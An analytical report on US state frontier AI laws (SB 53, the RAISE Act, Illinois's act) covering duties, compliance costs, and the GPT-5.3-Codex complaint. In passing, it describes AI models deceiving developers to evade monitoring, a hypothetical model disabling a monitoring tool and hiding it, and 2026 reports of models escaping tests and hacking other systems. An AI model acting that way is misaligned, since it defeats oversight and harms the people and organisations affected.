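The renewal rule applies "whenever" there is a material change, with no grace period. A private lab may gain a new 5 percent owner when it closes a funding round, and its statement is then arguably out of date until it files again. But companies negotiate funding rounds for weeks, so a lab could have the new form ready before closing.

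Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* imposes almost the same bar from 1 January 2027. The main difference is that developers must renew every year. California does not require registration or charge a fee.

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047, a vetoed 2024 bill, a stricter version of SB 53. SB 1047 could have delayed training directly, because it would have required developers to have a safety protocol, cybersecurity protections and shutdown controls in place before initial training began.

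Suppose a company has its chips ready on 1 March but can't finish its shutdown controls until 1 April. Under SB 1047, training would start on 1 April, and every later step would be delayed by 31 days unless the company made up the time. Under SB 53, training could start on 1 March, because the company has to describe its security practices truthfully but doesn't have to build any particular control before training.

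Even SB 1047 might not have delayed every training run. A developer could probably have reused the controls it built for one model on the next, so the delay would mainly have affected a company's first covered run or a new data centre.

### Training and internal use

A developer's own staff often use a model before the public does, for example to write code or help with research. California requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this internal use. Summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets in writing. They are exempt from disclosure under California's public records law.

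The developer can keep using the model without waiting for a reply from Cal OES. SB 53 requires Cal OES to receive the summaries and protect them, but doesn't empower it to reject one. New York and Illinois impose the same reporting duty, except that a developer there needs the regulator's agreement to depart from the three-month schedule. New York's current guidance sets quarterly deadlines, according to National Law Review.

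The framework is the more serious constraint on internal use, because a large developer must comply with the one it publishes. It has to explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally". Suppose a company has written in its framework that staff will not let a new model run experiments unsupervised until an outside assessor has tested it. If the assessor needs three weeks, the staff have to wait that long, and the attorney general can sue the company if they don't.

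A company can rewrite that condition. All three laws require a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but none requires advance notice. In principle, a developer could drop the condition, start the experiments the next day and publish the change weeks later. Until then, its website would still show the old version, and the laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework. A cautious company would therefore publish the change first, which needn't take long.

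The company sets the standard in its framework, so the framework can delay a model only until the company is willing to announce that it has lowered that standard. Having to announce this could be quite a strong restraint on a company that sells itself on safety.

### At release

In California, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report is short. It gives the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on them.

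Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the framework. They may put all this in a system card, the technical document that many labs already publish with a new model. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

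The report doesn't have to show that the model passed any evaluation. If no outsider evaluated the model, the developer can meet the requirement on outside evaluation by saying so, unless its framework promised one. The report isn't due when a company gives the model to outside testers, because the statute's definition of deployment excludes access mainly for development or evaluation.

New York repeats these requirements almost word for word. Illinois does too, but requires the large developers' summaries to be in a machine-readable format. Illinois sets no later start date for release reports, so that requirement appears to apply from January 2027, a year before the state requires the framework that the assessments are supposed to follow. In practice, developers can probably use the framework they already have for California and New York during that year.

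New York's 2026 amendment repealed the state's original ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm" and replaced the whole article that contained it. Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, according to National Law Review. The new article's sections, listed in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), range from definitions and transparency to registration and rulemaking, and none bars the release of a model for being too dangerous.

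Some descriptions of the act still include the ban. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) lists it because it covers the bill as Hochul first signed it. The original act was to take effect 90 days after it became law, which would have been 19 March 2026, but Hochul did not sign the amendment until 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Read literally, those dates would have put the ban in force for about a week.

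The amendment also narrowed the act in other ways. The original covered some smaller models that a developer had trained on a frontier model's output, if the computing cost more than $5 million, but the new definition of a frontier model has no such rule. In one respect the amendment broadened the act. The original counted a harm only if it was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and those activities were a "substantial factor" in it. That language is gone, as Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes, and it's now enough that the model would "materially contribute" to the harm.

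New York will still review the frameworks. A new research centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review what companies submit, The Paypers reported. The act doesn't require developers to wait for that review before releasing a model.

### After an incident

The three laws use the same definition of a critical safety incident. It covers unauthorised access to a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, if either causes death or bodily injury. It also covers any harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring also counts if the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

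Because of the injury condition, the theft of a model's weights is probably not a reportable incident in any of the three states if nobody is hurt. The federal bill would remove that condition (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The Frontier Act*).

The deadlines for reporting an incident start at different times. California gives developers 15 days from "discovering" the incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they learn enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. Suppose engineers see strange log entries on a Monday, have good reason by noon on Wednesday to think their model deceived them, and confirm it the following Monday. They must report to New York and Illinois by noon on Saturday, before they have confirmed the deception. California's 15 days might start on the Wednesday or the second Monday, depending on what counts as discovery.

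The report can be brief. Illinois asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and all three states let the developer amend the report later. The 24-hour warning about imminent danger goes to a suitable authority, such as the police. None of the three laws requires the developer to stop training, withdraw the model or wait for clearance after it reports.

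California and New York may also accept federal incident reports in place of their own if the federal reporting rules are at least equivalent to theirs, although developers would still have to send New York a copy of each report. Illinois would let a developer comply with its whole act by following a federal rule, but only if that rule also required comparable independent audits.

### Whistleblowers, false statements and penalties

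Some duties apply throughout a model's life. California forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the act to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. This protection covers only employees whose job includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out most of the staff. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors every quarter. An employee who sues successfully may recover legal fees. If the employee shows that protected activity contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way anyway.

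Illinois copies California's whistleblower rules that ban retaliation and require an internal reporting channel, but leaves out its special rules on legal fees and proof. New York's amended act has no whistleblower section.

All three laws forbid frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. They also forbid large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement made in good faith that was reasonable at the time is not a breach.

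California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and unlike in New York and Illinois, the cap doesn't rise for repeat offences. Before the amendment, New York's caps were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. On 17 November 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the new act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

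These penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A start-up below the revenue threshold still has the lighter duties, but none of the three acts sets a civil penalty for neglecting them. Other laws, such as those on deceptive business practices, might apply. The lack of civil penalties for start-ups weakens the argument that the frontier laws, as they stand, put them at a disadvantage.

The penalty sections let an attorney general sue for money. They don't mention orders to halt a training run or take a model off the market.

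### The yearly duties

All three states require a large developer to review its framework at least once a year. Illinois also requires the company to hire an independent third party for an annual audit, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as a significant step beyond the other two laws.

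The auditor must have relevant experience and access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees the unredacted versions of the published documents and anything else reasonably necessary, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and copy nothing.

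The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's section on frameworks and release reports, which is a narrower question than whether the model is safe. If a developer's framework describes a weak test and the developer carries it out properly, the auditor could find substantial compliance. The audit report must also explain any material deviations, recommend improvements and assess the developer's internal controls.

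The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The act doesn't tie any of this to a model's release. An auditor doesn't have to sign off first, and an unfavourable report doesn't suspend the model. The act requires the developer to "annually retain" an auditor but sets no deadline for finishing the audit. A slow audit wouldn't delay a release, but the work could take up the time of the people who run safety tests.

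The table sets the duties side by side. "Large" means that only large frontier developers have the duty.

| Duty | California | New York | Illinois | Can it stop or postpone training or release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration and fee (large) | None | From 2027; renew every 2 years | From 2027; renew every year | **Yes, both**, until the developer files and pays |
| Safety framework (large) | Since 2026 | From 2027 | From 2028 | **Yes**, if the framework itself sets a condition |
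| Summaries of internal-use risk (large) | Every 3 months, or the developer's own reasonable schedule | Every 3 months, unless the office agrees otherwise | Every 3 months, unless the agency agrees otherwise | No |
| Release report (large developers add risk summaries) | At or before release | At or before release | At or before release; summaries machine-readable | **Yes, release only**, until the developer publishes it |
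| Incident report | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes | No |
| Ban on false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Independent audit (large) | None | None | Every year from 2028 | No |
| Maximum penalty (large) | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | No |

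### A 60-day release under all three laws

Suppose a large frontier developer operates in all three states in mid-2028, when every duty is in force. It finishes training a model on day 0 and plans to release it on day 60. The other figures here are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic.

The company has registered, paid its fees and published a framework. Its safety tests end on day 45, and it then needs 15 days for a management review and launch preparations. It would run the same tests and need the same 15 days without the laws. Separate staff write the release report and need five days after the last test to finish it. The test results give no reason under the framework to delay release. On day 20 the company learns of a reportable incident involving an older model, and a different team handles the incident.

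| Day | What happens | Days added to the release date |
|---|---|---|
| Before 0 | Registration is current in New York and Illinois | 0 |
| 20 | Company learns of the incident involving the older model | 0 |
| 23 | Incident reports due in New York and Illinois | 0 |
| 30 | Quarterly summaries of internal-use risk due in all three states | 0 |
| 35 | Incident report due in California | 0 |
| 40 | Auditor delivers the annual report | 0 |
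| 50 | Staff finish the release report | 0 |
| 60 | Company publishes the report and releases the model | 0 |
| 70 | Audit summary and redacted audit report due | 0 |

The whistleblower rules and the ban on false statements apply throughout this calendar without adding to it. Of the documents due after day 0, only the release report can delay the release, and it is ready ten days early.

The result would change if the company wanted to release the model as soon as testing ended. There would then be no launch preparations during which to write the report, so the report would delay the release by five days. But a company that would have published a system card anyway might have needed four of those days for it, in which case the laws would have caused only one day of the delay.

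The delay could be much longer if the tests go badly. Suppose they show on day 45 that the model can give serious help with a biological weapon, and the company has promised in its framework not to release such a model without new safeguards. The safeguards take 40 days, so the model comes out on day 85 instead of day 60. The laws caused this 25-day delay only if the company would have quietly broken its promise without them. A defender of the laws would say they are meant to cause this kind of delay.

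Under SB 1047, the delay could have come before day 0. If the company in the earlier example had started training 31 days late because its shutdown controls weren't ready, the model would have come out on day 91. New York's original release ban would have lasted until releasing the model no longer created an unreasonable risk. The developer would have had to judge when that was, knowing that the attorney general might disagree.

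### Terms that could make a careful developer wait

A substantially modified model needs a new release report, but the laws don't define "substantially modified". The developer must explain in its framework how it decides. That gives the developer a lot of control, though a cautious one may count relatively small changes as substantial to avoid a dispute.

Reporting requirements are more likely to delay small updates than big launches. Staff can write the report for a new model during its weeks of testing. But if a fix is ready to ship and the company decides it needs a report that takes two days to write, the fix ships two days late. A developer that improves its models every week could therefore face more delay than one that releases a new model twice a year.

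The deception clause in the incident definition is also hard to apply. Suppose a model switches off a monitoring tool during an ordinary coding test and hides that it did. The exception for tests that try to provoke deception doesn't seem to apply, because the developer designed the test to measure coding. The developer still has to decide whether the episode shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", and reasonable engineers could disagree. It might pause a training run while it investigates, although no state requires that. It can file a short report and amend it later, so it has less reason to wait for certainty.

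It's also unclear who counts as the developer of a modified model. The computing total includes fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". This phrase could cover only a developer's changes to its own models. It could also cover a start-up that lightly adapts another company's frontier model. The start-up would then count as having trained a frontier model itself, since the original run already exceeds the threshold. Under this broader reading, it would have to publish a basic report before releasing its version, a small task but one it might not expect.

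New York's DIGIT could settle some of these questions, because the act lets it write regulations. SB 53 gives no California agency a similar general power, so the courts or the legislature will probably have to settle them there.

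## What compliance costs a frontier developer

No developer has published an audited figure for the cost of complying with SB 53, and no independent body appears to have estimated it. The available estimates concern similar rules or early drafts, and most come from people with a stake in the outcome. They suggest that a large developer spends between a few hundred thousand and a few million dollars a year. A much more pessimistic calculation puts the cost of all three state laws at $28.5 million, which would hurt a company with $500 million in revenue but equals about five hours of Anthropic's revenue.

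### Existing estimates

California's fiscal analyses of SB 53 don't help much, because they estimate only the state's costs, not what developers would spend. In *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Appropriations estimated that the state's Department of Justice would need $1.1 million in the first year and about $2 million a year after that for eight staff and outside consultants. That estimate was based on the July 2025 text, which still included audits. The final text gave much of this work to the Office of Emergency Services. The California Legislature's floor analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), put that office's costs in the low millions of dollars a year.

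The most detailed estimate of a developer's costs, The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), covers the strictest version of the EU's rules then under negotiation. It assumed that a developer would add five people to its existing safety testers. Three would be operations and legal staff on €200,000 a year, and two would be specialists on about €425,000, the highest salary it found in an Anthropic job advertisement. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the five would work for a little over five months and cost about €644,000. Outside evaluators would cost another €410,000, assuming the model failed its first evaluation and needed a second. Documentation and a quality management system would add €360,000, for a total of about €1.4 million per model.

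The Future Society, which campaigns for AI regulation, used this result to recommend stricter rules. It described the cost as 0.07 percent of the investment in such a model, but the total is more useful than that percentage. The €2 billion investment includes buying all the chips, which the developer can reuse for later models. The same cost would be 2 percent of, say, a €70 million training run on rented chips. On the other hand, the European draft required more than SB 53 does. Developers would have had to reduce risks to health, the environment and democracy, whereas SB 53 mostly requires them to describe how they handle catastrophic risks.

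Rinehart (2025), a critic of the state laws, reached a lower figure in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*. He asked several leading language models to read an early draft of the RAISE Act and estimate the hours a frontier developer would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At $250 an hour, the first year would cost between about $270,000 and $700,000. These figures are chatbots' guesses, not measurements, and Rinehart took the wide range as a sign that the costs were unpredictable. But even the highest estimate is less than a year and a half of one employee's time, although he was arguing against the bill and the draft included regular audits and a ban on unreasonably risky releases.

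A federal estimate comes from a rule the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024, which would have required quarterly reports from companies training models above the same 10^26 threshold and from owners of very large computing clusters. The department estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total and said that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds (Federal Register, 2024). That is about 330 hours each if all 15 reported, or 1,000 if only five did. The questions would have covered security, ownership of model weights and safety test results, so they overlap with the state laws. However, developers would not have had to publish their answers, and an agency that wants to adopt a rule has some reason to make the burden look small.

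Developers have given opinions rather than figures. Anthropic told California legislators that SB 53 would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". A company that already follows these practices spends little to comply, and it gains if the law makes its rivals spend more. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Chamber of Progress said the law would take "significant time and resources" but did not estimate either.

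People have drawn similar conclusions from the EU's code of practice. In *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* (Gounardes and Bores, 2025), the New York act's sponsors argued that by signing the code, dozens of developers had shown such rules were workable. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, wrote in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the heaviest requirements in that draft were "(mostly) feasible for big companies." However, companies can still find feasible rules expensive to follow.

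### CCIA's $600 billion

CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) puts the federal savings from preemption at $600 billion, by far the largest number in this debate. CCIA lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, reached the total by adding the results of two very different calculations.

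The smaller estimate covers the roughly $1.3 trillion that the government pays consultants, accountants and other professional contractors over ten years. Wagener assumed that AI makes its users 15 percent more productive and that uniform rules would raise adoption by 20 percent. He multiplied these to get a 3 percent gain in productivity, worth $39 billion if contractors pass all of it on in lower prices. The multiplication is valid only if adoption rises by 20 percentage points, meaning that another fifth of all the contractors' workers start using AI. If 40 percent already used it and that share rose by a fifth, only another 8 percent of workers would start using it, and the saving would be about $16 billion.

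The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, has forecast that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035. Wagener spread that gain over the decade, which gives about $3.2 trillion in additional output, and assumed that the Treasury would collect 17.3 percent of it.

But the 1.5 percent is a forecast of AI's total effect on the economy, as Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's journal, explains. It isn't an estimate of the effect of preemption. Wagener labelled the larger economy "GDP With Federal Preemption" and compared it with an economy that gets none of the gain. The calculation therefore assumes that AI will add nothing to GDP in ten years unless Congress acts, and it doesn't depend on what any state law requires. If preemption caused a fifth of the gain instead of all of it, the revenue would be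 about $112 billion, but there is no particular evidence for a fifth either.

Wagener's estimate of the value of preemption changes with the forecast of AI's economic effect, even if the state laws stay the same. He called the estimate conservative because he had used the lowest of four forecasts, but that doesn't address this problem. The highest forecast, from the investment company Vanguard, implies a gain about eight times as large. Under the same method, preemption would then be worth about $4.5 trillion in tax revenue.

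In May, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), he had put the saving much lower, at up to $269 billion. The contracting part was larger then, at $65 billion, because he assumed that AI made workers 25 percent more productive. The tax part was only $204 billion, because he assumed that AI would add the same $120 billion to GDP every year. In November he assumed the yearly gain would grow to $659 billion by 2035. The total more than doubled because he changed his assumptions about AI, not because of anything in the legislative record.

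The estimate contains nothing specific to frontier laws. Its count of enacted state laws comes from a list last updated on 10 July 2025, before any governor had signed a frontier law, so it almost certainly includes none of them. CCIA describes costs to consulting firms, which might have to certify one model for California and another for New York, or keep their offices in different states from working together. The frontier laws don't require such certification and place no duties on a consulting firm that only uses AI.

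Frontier laws could still affect tax revenue if they delayed the models that everyone else adopts. Based on CCIA's figures, delaying all AI gains by a week would reduce output by about one week of the 2035 gain, or $12.7 billion, and tax revenue by about $2 billion over the decade. Those losses aren't trivial, but someone would first have to show that the laws cause a week's delay.

### A worked estimate

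The table gives low and high estimates of what a large developer might spend on compliance each year. All the figures are assumptions, and readers can replace any they disagree with.

| Yearly cost | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | $0.6 million (2 people at $300,000) | $6 million (12 people at $500,000) |
| Outside counsel | $0.3 million (300 hours at $1,000) | $4.5 million (3,000 hours at $1,500) |
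| Evaluations it would not otherwise run | None | $6 million (4 releases at $1.5 million) |
| **California alone** | **$0.9 million** | **$16.5 million** |
| Filing in New York and Illinois as well | $0.8 million | $7 million |
| Illinois audit, from 2028 | $0.5 million | $5 million |
| **All three states** | **$2.2 million** | **$28.5 million** |

The low case assumes a developer that already tests its models and publishes system cards, but it still includes two employees who work a combined 4,000 hours or so a year, well above Rinehart's highest figure. In the high case, the developer pays $1.5 million for new evaluations at every release, somewhat more than The Future Society allowed for internal and external evaluations together. This estimate is generous because no state law prescribes particular tests, but a company might run more of them if it worried that its published framework looked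 inadequate. The low figure for the audit is close to The Future Society's price for an outside evaluation, and the high figure is ten times as much.

Anthropic said in May 2026 that its revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year. As a share of revenue, the costs are:

| Yearly revenue | California alone | All three states |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 0.18% to 3.3% | 0.44% to 5.7% |
| $47 billion | 0.002% to 0.035% | 0.005% to 0.06% |

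The high-case cost would equal three weeks of revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold. A company of that size is unlikely to release four frontier models in a year and need twelve people for the paperwork, so its real costs should be nearer the low end. But a framework has to cover the same ten subjects whether the company has 300 employees or 5,000, and any fixed cost is 94 times as large a share of revenue for a company at the threshold as for Anthropic.

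The estimate leaves out changes a company makes for fear of being sued, such as an extra month of testing before a release. That month could cost more than everything in the table.

### Fines and the price of a day's delay

Anthropic takes in $47 billion a year, or about $129 million a day, so California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation equals about 11 minutes of its revenue. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade groups CCIA and TechNet told legislators that $1 million was excessive for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes, according to the California Legislature analysis. Their case is better for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, which needs about 17 hours to take in $1 million.

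Releasing a model one day late costs a developer less than the $129 million it earns in a day, because its older models keep selling. A full day's revenue is therefore the wrong figure to compare with the fine. If the new model would immediately add 10 percent to revenue, a day's delay holds back $12.9 million. Part of that is only deferred, because some customers will spend the same money a day later. If three quarters of it eventually arrives, the company loses about $3.2 million.

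That is still more than California's maximum fine. Suppose a model is ready but the company's release report needs one more day of work. If the company cared only about money and California, it would release the model without the report and pay the fine. If it also faced first-violation fines in New York and Illinois, the total could reach $3 million, and the choice would be close. A court might count several violations, and customers and legislators might react badly, so a real company would probably finish the report. But the fines alone are too small to make a company as large as Anthropic hold back a model for long.

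For a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold, the same 10 percent is about $137,000 a day, so California's maximum fine equals about a week's delay. That developer has a much stronger financial reason than a larger one to delay a release until its paperwork is done.

Because delay is so expensive, a rich developer also has reason to spend more on compliance. If only the report is holding up a release, and another $1 million in staff would finish it a day sooner, Anthropic should spend the money. A large compliance budget could therefore come with almost no delay. Spending more can't always save time, though, because a company can't quickly hire more of the few specialists who understand its safety tests.

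### Three states instead of one

CCIA warned in *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (October 2025) that differences between the two states would create a "medley of compliance burdens". Hochul's amendment later removed most of the differences CCIA listed. The main one left is New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

A developer can now write one framework detailed enough for New York and use it in all three states, and it can do the same with its release reports and quarterly summaries. The low estimate of $0.8 million for New York and Illinois therefore assumes half of one employee's time, 150 hours of legal advice and a $250,000 fee to each of two regulators. The high estimate of $7 million assumes three employees, 1,000 hours of legal advice and two fees of $2 million each.

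The fees are the least certain part. New York divides the cost of its regulatory office among the large developers, so each company's fee depends on the office's budget and how many companies register. If the office cost $2 million, about what California's Department of Justice expected to spend, eight developers would each pay $250,000. If it cost $10 million, five developers would each pay $2 million. In both cases, fees make up more than half of the extra cost. A federal law that replaced the state filings would save developers this money only if the federal regulator didn't charge them for its own work.

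California and New York don't require an audit, so the Illinois audit doesn't duplicate their rules. CCIA objected in an October article that an independent audit would impose "inflexible compliance costs" without making anyone safer. That objection would apply equally to an audit required by Congress.

If the other 47 states copied the template, and each cost as much as New York or Illinois, a developer would spend an extra $19 million to $165 million a year. That is at most 0.35 percent of Anthropic's revenue, but 4 to 33 percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold. The cost per state would probably fall as staff reused the same documents, unless states began to require different things. The objection to fifty separate state rulebooks is therefore weak for the largest developers, but it would be serious for a company that had just crossed the threshold.

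### Smaller developers

Nearly every start-up trains below 10^26 operations and so has no duties under these laws. A start-up above that threshold with little revenue might spend 100 hours a year complying with the lighter duties, which at $250 an hour comes to $25,000. If it is cautious and relies on outside lawyers, compliance might take 1,000 hours at an average of $600, or $600,000. For a company that has just spent $70 million on a training run, even the higher figure is less than 1 percent of the cost of that run.

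The choice of threshold greatly affects the duties of a developer that spends heavily on training but has no revenue. The original RAISE Act applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for training. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* pointed out that it would have covered companies such as Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by Ilya Sutskever, that train large models without earning revenue. Under the amended act, such a company has only the lighter duties until its revenue passes $500 million, however much it spends on training.

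The revenue test counts affiliates, so a lab with no sales of its own could still have the full duties if a large company controls it. In their letter on SB 53, the three trade groups quoted the California working group's warning that such tests may cover big companies in other industries that are "simply exploring the use of AI". It would be unusual for a bank to train a model using 10^26 operations, but a bank that did could afford the compliance costs.

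In that letter, the trade groups also complained that SB 53 is too easy on small developers. They argued that small companies can build models as risky as those of large ones, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek, and that the law should be based on the risk of the model instead of the size of the developer. This may be good safety policy, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that frontier laws hurt start-ups most, because the groups were objecting to the size-based rule that protects start-ups.

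Legislators had just strengthened that protection. They raised SB 53's revenue threshold from $100 million in the July 2025 text to $500 million in September to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The claim about smaller entrants is therefore mostly wrong for start-ups and partly right for companies just over the threshold. If a developer's revenue grows from $499 million to $501 million, its yearly compliance costs in the three states could rise from at most a few hundred thousand dollars to $2.2 million or more.

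Start-ups that build on other companies' models could also suffer indirectly. The AI Alliance, an industry group that promotes open-source AI, opposed the 2025 RAISE bill, arguing that providers of free models would bar New York companies from using them. Those companies would then have to pay for an alternative or use an older model. That version of the bill still contained the ban on unreasonably risky releases, which is hard for a provider to comply with when anyone can download and alter its model. The ban has since been removed, so providers have much less reason to bar New York companies.

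## Whether training and release schedules have changed since the laws took effect

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026, but neither is known to have blamed a state law. They were responding mainly to models that had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems. Measures of AI progress show no slowdown after California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January, although they are too imprecise to detect a delay of a few weeks. The New York and Illinois laws do not take effect until 2027, so the evidence so far covers only California's.

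### Safety documents before and after SB 53

The largest developers published safety frameworks well before any state required them. Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI released its Preparedness Framework that December. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 and Meta in February 2025. Most of these companies also published system cards with their main models.

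*Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the Cal OES web page where developers file their reports, says that major developers had already made frontier AI frameworks an industry practice, but that some developers' reporting was neither consistent nor sufficient. For example, xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card and published one the following month. SB 53 would have required a report on the day of release. A developer that publishes its reports after release, as xAI did, is therefore the most likely to lose time under the law, though it could avoid most of the delay by starting the report earlier.

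OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May, almost five months after California's SB 53 took effect. The framework names SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice as the rules it is meant to satisfy. It doesn't name New York's or Illinois's act, but those cover nearly the same subjects, so OpenAI could probably adapt the framework for them without much work.

The framework covers cyberattacks, biological and similar weapons, manipulation of the public and loss of control over a model. It sorts models into three tiers of capability for each of these risks except manipulation. In the middle tier for biological and chemical threats, for instance, a model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon. OpenAI tests each covered model before release to estimate which tier it has reached. If the risk remaining after safeguards is higher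 than the company considers acceptable, it must add more safeguards before releasing the model.

That condition could delay a release, but OpenAI had adopted a similar one before SB 53 became law. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company said it would not deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it had sufficiently reduced the risk. For a model at the next level, "Critical", it also promised safeguards during development, whether or not it planned to release the model.

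The 2026 document is less explicit about development. It applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released, and only in some cases to internal use. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework alongside it, partly to describe practices that go beyond what the law requires. This may limit what California can enforce, because SB 53 requires a company to follow its frontier AI framework, and OpenAI has named the 2026 document as that framework. Breaking a promise in the Preparedness Framework might then violate SB 53 only if OpenAI had also misled the public about it.

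In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. In February 2026, the law's second month in effect, the company rewrote the voluntary policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. That pledge was one of the promises most likely to slow the company's development. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026).

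KQED reported that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that regularly grades nine AI companies on safety, warned in 2026 that many frontier developers were quietly retreating from their commitments. Competition may explain this better than SB 53 does, although a company that risks a fine for breaking a promise also has a reason to promise less.

It is hard to say how much of the new paperwork SB 53 caused, because OpenAI wrote one document for both California and Europe. Some of its contents address only European rules, such as the requirement that OpenAI consider every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists other existing commitments, including testing by the federal government before release and cooperation with Britain's AI Security Institute. A developer with all of these arrangements would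 have done much of its safety reporting without SB 53.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had placed in its "High" category for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, soon alleged that the release violated OpenAI's own framework and therefore the law. OpenAI disputed the allegation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

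The dispute was about one condition in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project read it as requiring special safeguards for any model with high cyber risk, to stop the model from deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research. The group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put those safeguards in place before release.

OpenAI replied that a model needs those safeguards only if it also has "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the system card.

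The Midas Project answered that OpenAI couldn't be sure about the model's autonomy. The company admits it has no definitive test for autonomy and relies on indirect ones, and an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led international benchmarks for completing tasks independently. Nathan Calvin of Encode also thought the framework's wording was clear and that OpenAI should have changed it before the release if the company no longer meant to follow it.

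California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no outcome has become public. When the state sued OpenAI in November over July's hacking incident, it relied on unfair competition and public nuisance law, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

OpenAI released the model without the disputed safeguards, which it said its framework didn't require. If the Midas Project was right that the framework did require them, OpenAI should have held the model back until it had built them, and the threat of a fine wasn't enough to make it wait. Tyler Johnston, who founded the group, said that under SB 53 a company only has to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it".

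The complaint could still have made OpenAI more careful about its wording. In the framework it published in May, decisions about whether a model has crossed a threshold rest on "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". An outsider would struggle to prove that a company had broken such a rule. But OpenAI may have had other reasons for that wording, since judging a model from many imperfect tests requires some discretion.

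### Why developers paused training or held back models

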